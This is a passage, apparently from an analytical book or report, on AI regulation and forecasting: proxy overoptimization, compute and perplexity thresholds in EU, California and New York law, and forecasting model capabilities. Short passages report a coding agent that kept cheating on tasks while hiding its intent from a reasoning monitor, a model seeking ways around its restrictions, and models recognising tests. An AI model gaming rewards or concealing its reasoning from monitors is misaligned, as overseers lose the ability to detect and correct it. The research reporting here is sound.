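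One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one the proxy scored highest. The gain in the gold score then followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* measures how far the answers had moved from the model's original ones, and *α* and *β* are fitted constants. The gain is largest when *d* is *α*/2*β*. Missing that point by 10% loses only 1% of the gain, so this curve is also flat near its best point. Going twice as far loses the whole gain, and going further makes the answers worse than those of the original model. Unlike a developer who sees the loss jump, one who watches only the proxy's score gets no warning, because that score keeps improving past the best point.

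Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies could be optimized further before the gold model's score fell, and that the constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. A developer could use this pattern to estimate when to stop optimizing. However, the gold model was a substitute for people, so the developer would need to check the estimate against human judgements.

Later studies found similar problems in newer methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that when models were trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, quality often began to decline before the first pass through the data was complete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a coding agent when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under heavy optimization, the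 agent kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning. A developer who chose the penalty's strength to minimize the monitor's alarms would have picked a setting that hid the cheating.

Models can also behave differently when developers have changed nothing that seems important. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification, meaning that many different models look equally good on the training data and the usual tests. They trained sets of models that differed only in their random seeds. The models did almost equally well on ordinary test data but differed on unfamiliar inputs, such as retinal images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

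A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen had trained 100 copies of a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On sentences that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The later experiments with grammar and parentheses, described in the previous section, produced the same kind of split.

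Lourie and colleagues rely on a seemingly contrary finding that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have similar capabilities. But their own check of this finding used average scores on standard multiple-choice tests, and two models with matching averages can still differ on unusual inputs.

It isn't clear how much ordinary hyperparameters contribute to these differences, but the learning rate plausibly does. In the experiments on sharpness described earlier, the curvature of the loss levelled off near 2/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate would roughly double that level. A change that barely affects the loss may therefore lead training to a different kind of solution. Researchers have not established whether such a change makes a large model more or less likely to deceive people or exceed its authority.

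A developer can guard against such effects by directly testing the behaviour of the model they intend to release. Results from another run with the same settings are weaker evidence, because a new random seed alone may change the behaviour. If several learning rates give losses within 0.002 of one another, the developer can choose the model that behaves best and give up almost no performance.

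## Setting compute and capability thresholds

A developer who picks a learning rate can test the finished model before relying on it, but legislators who set a threshold have to write one rule for hundreds of models, most of which nobody has trained yet. The rule needs to put most of the dangerous models above the threshold without including too many harmless ones. Legislators don't need to predict how any particular model will behave to write such a rule.

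Suppose 20 of the next 1,000 models are dangerous, and a threshold catches 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 harmless ones. About 84% of the models above the threshold would be harmless. That may be acceptable, depending on what companies have to do once their models cross the threshold.

### Reports and bans

Suppose each dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage. Reporting a model to a regulator costs the company $100,000 and, if the model is dangerous, prevents 5% of the damage by giving officials early warning. Reporting all 116 models above the line would cost $11.6 million and prevent $900 million of damage. It would break even if only one in 500 of those models were dangerous.

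A ban would prevent all of the damage, but it might deprive people of benefits worth $500 million per model. Banning all 116 models would then sacrifice $58 billion in benefits to prevent $18 billion of damage. By the cost-loss rule, a ban at that cost is worthwhile only if more than half of the models it covers are dangerous. At this threshold, about 16% are dangerous, which is far more than enough to justify the reporting duty but far too few to justify a ban.

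Officials can clear the harmless models by following up the reports with tests, but they will probably never look at the two dangerous models below the line, because nobody had to report them. If a threshold triggers only a light duty, legislators can therefore set it low and accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to society. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold is about 17 times the compute used to train Chinchilla.

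The law provides ways to correct errors in both directions. A company can contest the presumption by showing from its model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

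California's threshold is ten times higher. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, but it affects how easily a company can afford to comply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Developers could have stayed under that threshold more easily as computation got cheaper. The amended text from the New York State Senate drops the cost threshold and uses California's definition.

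| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft and attack |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |
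| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California, but with 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that enforces the law |

Both state laws require companies to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the costs. For other violations, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

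None of these laws bans a model just for exceeding a compute threshold. They mostly require companies to keep records, run tests and report the results to officials, so a false alarm does limited damage. The EU's duties to evaluate models and mitigate risks are more burdensome than reporting, so the right to contest the presumption matters more there.

### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Training a model with more compute tends to lower its loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if misused, and people are likely to use them more widely and depend on them more, which makes their failures more serious.

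Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Its advantages are mostly practical. A company can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, so a law can apply before the model exists. The provider of the chips can check the figure without seeing the company's secrets. A company that uses less compute to avoid the law will usually get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect small companies.

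Training compute is simple to calculate. An Nvidia A100 chip, which many companies have used for training, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that speed, 1,000 of them would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold. Companies disagree about exactly what to count, but a 20% counting error would rarely change which generation of models the law covered. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and at that rate a 20% increase takes about seven weeks.

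Heim and Koessler argue that a company whose model exceeds the compute threshold should notify the government and test the model. The test results, rather than compute alone, should determine which safeguards the model ultimately needs. They accept that regulators might require some safeguards as a precaution based on compute, provided that companies can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They consider direct estimates of risk and capability better guides to danger, but these are harder to obtain and mostly come too late to use as a first filter.

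### Hooker's objection

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that governments were relying on a link between compute and risk that they did not understand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling it "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways around a compute threshold. A developer can distil a model, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and get similar capabilities with much less computation. A developer can also fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the computation used for pretraining. And people can use more computation when they run a model, by letting it reason at length or generating many answers and keeping the best.

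California's and New York's definitions partly prevent developers from using fine-tuning to stay below the threshold, because they count the compute for the original training run together with that for later changes. They don't explicitly include the compute used to train a model that then teaches a smaller one. None of the three laws' thresholds counts the compute used to run a model after training. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each hard problem in a single attempt, and someone can recognise a correct answer, 50 independent attempts at each will solve about 92% of the problems with no additional training compute.

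Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised some relevant problems but had paid too little attention to what compute thresholds are for. If a threshold only decides who must report and run tests, the relationship between compute and risk can be quite loose. This is a good answer to the objection that compute is an imperfect proxy, but a weaker one to the objection that the relationship is changing, because a threshold that works well today may miss most of the dangerous models in a few years. Heim and Koessler expected the relationship to change gradually.

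### How quickly a threshold ages

How gradual it is depends on how fast training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold, in years, is

$$t = \frac{1}{\log_{10} g}$$

Published estimates of *g* include 3, 6, 16 and 60. The table applies them to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly improvement | Time until the capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP | FLOP needed after two years |
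|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10²² |

If the estimate of 16 is right, developers will be able to reproduce such a capability two years from now with less computation than Chinchilla used in 2022. The spread among the estimates is a problem for legislators, who may need to revise a law every two years or every seven months depending on which estimate is right. The estimates may differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an improvement in efficiency. For example, a developer who can copy a stronger model's answers needs much less computation to reach the same capability than one who can't.

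The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both criteria favour keeping some measure of compute. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP just after one review would need only 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the next, even if the legislature followed each recommendation at once.

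The difficulty with lowering the threshold is that it would then cover many models well behind the best of the time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, 81 of them with more than 10²⁶. Even on the slowest efficiency estimate, two years of adjustments would lower California's threshold from 10²⁶ FLOP to about the EU's 10²⁵. If the forecast is right, that would roughly double the number of models it covers.

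Whether officials should still worry about such models depends on the law's purpose. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the systemic-risk category covers the most advanced models at a given time and others with an equivalent impact. A threshold that rose with the largest training runs would suit the first group. But a model that can help someone build a weapon remains as dangerous after a better one appears, unless people have improved their defences. Heim and Koessler list society's ability to cope with attacks among the reasons for moving a threshold, and they don't think it is obvious which way thresholds should move over time.

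### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the computation used in pretraining. Scaling laws described pretraining, and later training usually took only about 1% as much computation. The largest ordinary case they knew of took 14%. Developers also fine-tuned models so often that recounting each time would have been impractical.

That advice is now outdated, because RL has since become a major part of training. The legislators made the better choice. California and New York explicitly count compute used for RL, and one of the AI Act's recitals counts compute used for anything developers do to improve a model before release. If a company used 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ for RL, the two state laws would cover its model, but the model would fall below the laws' threshold under Heim and Koessler's method. However, adding the two figures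 assumes that an operation used for RL adds as much risk as one used for pretraining, which nobody has shown.

A newer and better model may use less training compute than an older one, even counting RL. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Ranking the two models by training compute would therefore probably place the less capable one higher.

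When a compute threshold is used as a filter, that error matters only if the threshold falls between the two models. GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence against using compute to decide which of the leading models needs the strictest safeguards, but much weaker evidence against using it to separate the leading models from thousands of small ones. Hooker's criticism applies most strongly to a threshold near the frontier that legislators rarely revise. California's threshold will fit that description unless the annual reviews lead to changes.

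### Capability thresholds

California's law combines the two kinds of threshold. A large developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must define its own thresholds for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, test whether the model has reached them, and apply safeguards based on the results. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

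Capability tests avoid the problem of efficiency because a good test will reveal that a small model can plan a cyberattack, however little computation went into its training. But this law does not require companies below the compute threshold to run such tests. The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, where it warned that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that this may require further legislation.

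A capability threshold must also allow for improvements made after the test. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pretraining, such as better prompts and tools, can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the growth rate of fourfold a year, that equals 1.2 to 2.2 years of progress. If a company tests a model without these techniques and sets its threshold exactly where the danger begins, it could approve a model that users later improve well past that point. To avoid this, it can test with the best techniques available and set the threshold lower to leave room for techniques not yet invented.

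Neither state specifies where companies should set their capability thresholds. New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to promise less. Two companies could comply fully while defining a dangerous cyber capability very differently, and an official comparing their reports might not be able to tell which model was more capable.

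### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity as a common scale for comparing their models, and agree on limits that nobody will cross until people can understand and monitor AI systems better. To start the process, he published OpenAI's own scores since GPT-3.5, even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

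Pachocki argues that pretraining gives a model abilities that are hard to predict, and that later training and prompting bring them out. He considers perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, the best measure of pretraining. It stays informative as models improve, while tests of particular skills go out of date. The problems that challenged GPT-3 were mostly too easy for GPT-4, and modern problems would have been pointless to give GPT-2.

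The scores are the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss. OpenAI measured them mainly on its internal code. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
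| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki is particularly worried that AI systems will discover better pretraining methods. OpenAI gave its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before one, after an upgrade, began solving them in quick succession. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027, and that work on monitoring would probably not keep up. Such advances would not trigger a compute threshold, because the models would improve without using more computation, but they would lower perplexity and so could trigger a threshold based on it.

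On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, extended the idea in the company's proposal for shared standards. They call for limits on AI's intelligence relative to people's, which developers could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. They want the decision on the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, because this has become harder as models have improved.

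Altman and Brockman also want to keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI began its September pause without knowing whether its rivals were applying comparable standards. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't.

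### Comparing scores across companies

Pachocki admits that perplexity scores are difficult to compare because companies test on different text and train on different mixtures of data. For example, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 and GPT-3.5's score is 0.99, but much of that difference could exist because computer code is more predictable than ordinary writing.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.2, the second has a higher loss per token but a lower total loss (240 against 250), so it predicts the passage better. Dividing each total by the number of bytes and converting to bits gives 0.36 bits per byte for the first model and 0.35 for the second, which ranks them correctly.

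With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and got a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that the direct comparison worked because both companies use the same tokens. For wider comparisons, Suleyman suggested using bits per byte and different test data.

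A shared standard would also need text that no company had trained on. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because the test text is the company's private code. Publishing the text would let outsiders check the scores, but developers could then train on it, which would lower their scores without making their models more capable. An independent body could keep the text secret and run the tests, if companies trusted it with their models.

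### Abilities that perplexity misses

Perplexity also doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. Pachocki gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

Judging by OpenAI's scores, this omission seems large. Mowshowitz observes that the scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from training after pretraining, including the shift to models that reason at length. A regulator watching only perplexity would have seen little progress while the models became much more useful and potentially much more dangerous. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

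A limit on perplexity could make this worse. A company close to the limit could stop pretraining and put its remaining compute into RL, or let its models reason for longer. Its models would keep improving while their perplexity stayed within the limit. Compute thresholds that count RL are better in this respect, and the other evaluations that Altman and Brockman mention would also have to cover these improvements.

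*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity won't always select the most accurate one, because a more confident model has to be correspondingly more accurate to get a better score. For example, on a task with two possible answers, a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.59. A model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.70. The second model makes fewer mistakes, but its average loss is higher because each confident mistake adds so much to it.

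### Predictable loss and unpredictable danger

Loss is one of the most predictable quantities in AI, and developers can easily measure it throughout a training run. A company that agreed to stop at a score of 0.70 could plan for that point and see it approaching. This is a considerable advantage over capability tests, which may reveal a dangerous ability only after the model has acquired it. The advantage shrinks if AI systems start to improve pretraining quickly, because a scaling law fitted to the old methods would predict that the model would reach the threshold later than it actually did, though developers could still measure the loss during training.

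However, predicting when a model will reach 0.70 is different from predicting what it will be able to do at that score. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. Mowshowitz also questions whether the fall in perplexity caused the breakthrough in mathematics, since many other things about the models were improving at the same time. We can't tell which improvement was responsible from a handful of successive models from one company.

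The size of a drop in loss is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. If that floor were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the remaining avoidable loss. If it were 0.3, the same drop would remove only 15%. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller drops will bring larger gains in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals of loss could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability from one limit to the next.

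How dangerous a model is depends on its behaviour as well as its ability. Its perplexity on code doesn't directly show whether it will keep looking for ways around its restrictions, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Perplexity is therefore a good reason to examine a model more closely, since a false alarm would only waste some testing, but a much weaker reason to stop development.

OpenAI's proposal falls between those uses. A company would have to stop at the limit, but it could continue once it had shown that it could monitor its models. Perplexity would determine when the company had to provide that evidence, and an error in the timing would matter less if the evidence were good. Measuring how well the monitoring works would be harder. At that stage, Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests and current methods of checking their alignment to work less well. Today's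 monitors read a model's written reasoning, and he suggests that a successor to them could count as the milestone. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman have not specified how much misbehaviour such a monitor would have to catch before a company could go past the first limit.

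## Forecasting what a larger model will be able to do

Developers need time to prepare safeguards. If a new model will be able to plan cyberattacks, its developer has to build and test filters, monitoring and security before people start using the model, and some of that work has to begin before training does. The developer therefore needs to forecast downstream capability, meaning what the trained model can do on actual tasks. Forecasting loss isn't enough because, as Pachocki admits, a developer can predict a model's perplexity without knowing which abilities the model will have.

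The forecast can be inexact as long as it is right about whether the larger model will reach a dangerous level of capability and comes early enough for the developer to act on it.

### Two ways to forecast a score

The older method takes two steps. The developer uses a scaling law to predict the large model's loss from its compute, then uses a second curve, also fitted to smaller models, to convert that loss into a score on a particular test. The second curve is often S-shaped:

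$$\text{score} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

The score stays near its floor, *b*, while the loss *L* is high. As the loss falls, the score climbs fastest around *L*₀ and levels off near *a* + *b*. The constant *k* controls how steep the climb is.

Errors from both steps affect the predicted score. On a steep part of the curve, a fall of 0.01 in loss might add one percentage point, so an error of 0.03 in the predicted loss would shift the predicted score by 3 points. If the second curve is also wrong by 2 points, the total error is 5 points when both errors are in the same direction, and typically about 3.6 when they are independent. The developer also has to extend the second curve beyond its data, because the large model's loss will be lower than any loss measured so far.

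The direct method skips the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where *Q* is the share of questions the model answers correctly, *C* is its training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero. If ten times the compute raised a model's score from 50% to 70%, the formula predicts 83% after another tenfold increase.

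This method depends on only one curve, but the error still grows with distance from the last measured model. If the predicted score is 62% and the exponent is too high by 0.02, the true score would be about 61% at 6.7 times that model's compute and about 58% at 1,000 times.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted the formula to models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They used it to predict how models with up to 6.7 times as much compute would score on twelve standard tests. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7.

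They attribute the gap to compounding errors. On one science exam, a two-step formula fit the smaller models' scores better than one of the direct formulas but predicted the larger models' scores less accurately. A close fit to known models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will hold. Choosing between direct formulas is also difficult, because one that allows a bend in the curve had a slightly larger average error, at 2.5 points, but was more accurate on six of the twelve tests.

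The largest models in this experiment used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of Chinchilla's compute and a 250th of the EU's threshold. Krajewski and colleagues cite GPT-4 as a test at larger scale. OpenAI used smaller models, some with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, to forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems. The average followed a smooth curve, but on some individual problems larger models did worse than smaller ones.

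### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers have found downstream forecasts much less dependable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), scores rose along a simple curve as loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

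Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend could depend on details that seem unimportant. Comparing models trained on different data requires measuring loss on a common set of text. When they changed that text from web pages to computer code, the training data that had looked better for a question-answering task looked worse. They then compared ten tasks that two research groups had used. Scores on a test of common sense followed a smooth curve in one group's experiments but rose and fell in the other's. This may be partly because the groups gave the models different numbers of answer choices.

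The two sets of results are compatible, partly because the researchers chose different tasks. The Apple team used twelve popular tests and included code and mathematics in the training data, so its models could learn the skills the tests measured. When the team trained models only on general web text, the models' scores in code and mathematics stayed near chance.

The Apple team also kept the training recipe fixed, using the same design, optimizer and data throughout the main experiment. Poorly tuned hyperparameters would have added another source of error. Lourie and colleagues combined models trained by different groups on different data, which is closer to what an outsider has. A company forecasting its own next model is somewhere in between, because it controls the recipe but usually wants to improve it.

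The size of the extrapolation also matters, because a curve that bends sharply over a thousandfold increase in compute can look almost straight over a 6.7-fold increase. The studies also measured different things. Lourie and colleagues tested whether the curve had a particular simple shape, while the Apple team measured how far its predictions were from the actual scores. If models never improve on a task, there is no useful trend, but a prediction of no improvement will be almost exactly right.

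Sudden jumps are the most worrying of the irregular patterns for safety. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The formula therefore can't forecast an ability that the smaller models don't yet show. Before OpenAI's breakthrough on open mathematical problems, for example, there would have been no trend to extrapolate from its models' earlier failures.

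A better measure can sometimes make a seemingly sudden jump in ability predictable. If a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right, raising its reliability per step from 50% to 80% and then to 95% raises its success rate from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. Someone who scored only finished tasks would see a sudden leap that they could have predicted by scoring each step. But Lourie and colleagues note that some breakthroughs remain sudden even after researchers change the measure.

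### The best models and the rest of a run

Companies and users improve models after pretraining. To set a safeguard, a developer needs to know how capable the best resulting version could be, so a forecast of average capability may also be the wrong kind to use.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated this upper edge from thousands of publicly available models. The edge is the score that 98% of the finished models would not exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

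They fitted the edge to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the edge was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is good calibration, but it allows up to 4% of new models to exceed the edge, twice the intended share. It also doesn't measure how far they exceed it, which is important for a safeguard because one model far above the edge could matter more than dozens just over it.

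Mathematics was the main exception. The best expected score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% among the earliest models in the data to 94% among the latest. On a test of broad knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues found that models that had only been pretrained already scored close to the best expected level on knowledge but far below it on reasoning, so tests at that stage would badly underestimate what the finished models could do in mathematics.

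The checks compared older and newer models with similar amounts of compute, so the results show how long an estimate stays valid, but not whether it holds for a model larger than any in the data. If someone invents a much better training method, the estimate will be too low until researchers have measured models trained with it.

A developer can also revise a forecast once training has begun. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network trained on 144 earlier training runs. After seeing the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the scores for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks. The usual method, which converts loss into scores with an S-shaped curve, had an average error of 3.56 points even when given the correct future loss, so all of that error came from the conversion.

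Errors of this size are less impressive on some tests than on others. Models' scores on one test of social reasoning differed so little that always predicting the average past score would have given an error of only 2.4 points. Hu and colleagues' network cut that error to 0.8 points, but its error on a yes-or-no reading test was 5.3 points.

The network also gives a range for each prediction. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so it was only slightly overconfident. It was less reliable at choosing between training runs, picking the better of two 76.6% of the time. A forecast that needs a fifth of the run comes too late for a developer who must have safeguards ready before training, but it could still give some warning before the model reaches its full ability.

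### How close the danger line is

An error of 3 points matters more when the forecast is close to the score at which the danger begins. A company might forecast that a model will score 62%, give or take 3 points, on a test of cyberattack skills. If experts think the danger begins at 80%, the forecast is accurate enough for the company to conclude that the model will stay below that line, because the 18-point gap is more than three times the Apple team's largest average error on any test. If the danger begins at 63%, the company can't tell from the forecast which side of the line the model will be on. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the model has a 37% chance of crossing it.

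Under the cost-loss rule, a company should still prepare a cheap safeguard when the model has a 37% chance of crossing the line. To go without the safeguard and accept a 1% chance of crossing the line unprepared, the company needs the line to be at least 7 points above the forecast. If it accepts only a 0.1% chance, it needs a little over 9 points. These margins assume that large errors are as rare as the bell curve implies. A sudden jump in ability would violate that assumption.

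The result at 80% also depends on the company having forecast the score of the finished model rather than the pretrained one. By Heim and Koessler's figures, mentioned earlier, techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. On a test where ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 70%, a model that scores 62% after pretraining would reach 74% with a fivefold gain and 82% with a twentyfold gain. The finished model could therefore cross the line even if the forecast for the pretrained model was exactly right.

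Krajewski and colleagues warn that their formula covers only pretraining and doesn't give calibrated ranges for its predictions. Someone also has to decide which test score corresponds to real danger, and a 10-point error in that threshold would matter more than the 3-point error in the forecast.

### Turning a trend into lead time

Companies and governments often want to know when a model from any developer will reach a given level of ability. They can estimate this by extending a trend across successive models. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, mostly in software, and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

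If the horizon doubles every *T* days, the time left before it reaches a threshold is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{current horizon}}$$

In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 89 days using data since 2024, or 196 days using data since 2019. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a news report that puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and says that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

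| Doubling time | Lead time from half the threshold | From a quarter | From a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.9 months | 5.8 months | 9.7 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 12 months |
| 196 days | 6.4 months | 12.9 months | 21.4 months |

If a safeguard takes four months to prepare, a developer who starts when models are halfway to the threshold will finish about a month late on the fastest trend and more than two months early on the slowest. Starting at a quarter of the threshold leaves enough time on all three trends, at the risk of having the safeguard ready almost nine months before anyone needs it. Preparing too early is usually much less harmful than preparing too late, so the developer doesn't have to know which trend is right.

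Measurement error can be even larger than the disagreement between trends. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model's upper limit was difficult to estimate because it could do some of METR's hardest tasks. Someone using the 89-day trend to predict when models would cross a 40-hour threshold would have had about five months of lead time on the central estimate and almost nine on the lowest. On the highest estimate, the model had already crossed the threshold.

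Progress also comes in discrete releases. Lee points out that METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, released only two months earlier. When one release can double the horizon, a model at half the threshold may be a developer's last warning before the next model reaches it.

The trend can also speed up or slow down. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 as RL took up a larger share of compute. The newest figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still about tenfold a year.

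METR's researchers have since spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI is speeding up its own development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, a threshold that looked six months away on the old trend could be 2 to 4.6 months away.

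There are two reasons to be somewhat cautious about that finding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The underlying index also measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement.

### Tests and real work

Extending a trend assumes that test tasks resemble the tasks people care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that test tasks no longer do. Using data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released about their research work, he calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person at most about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend to current models gives limits 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

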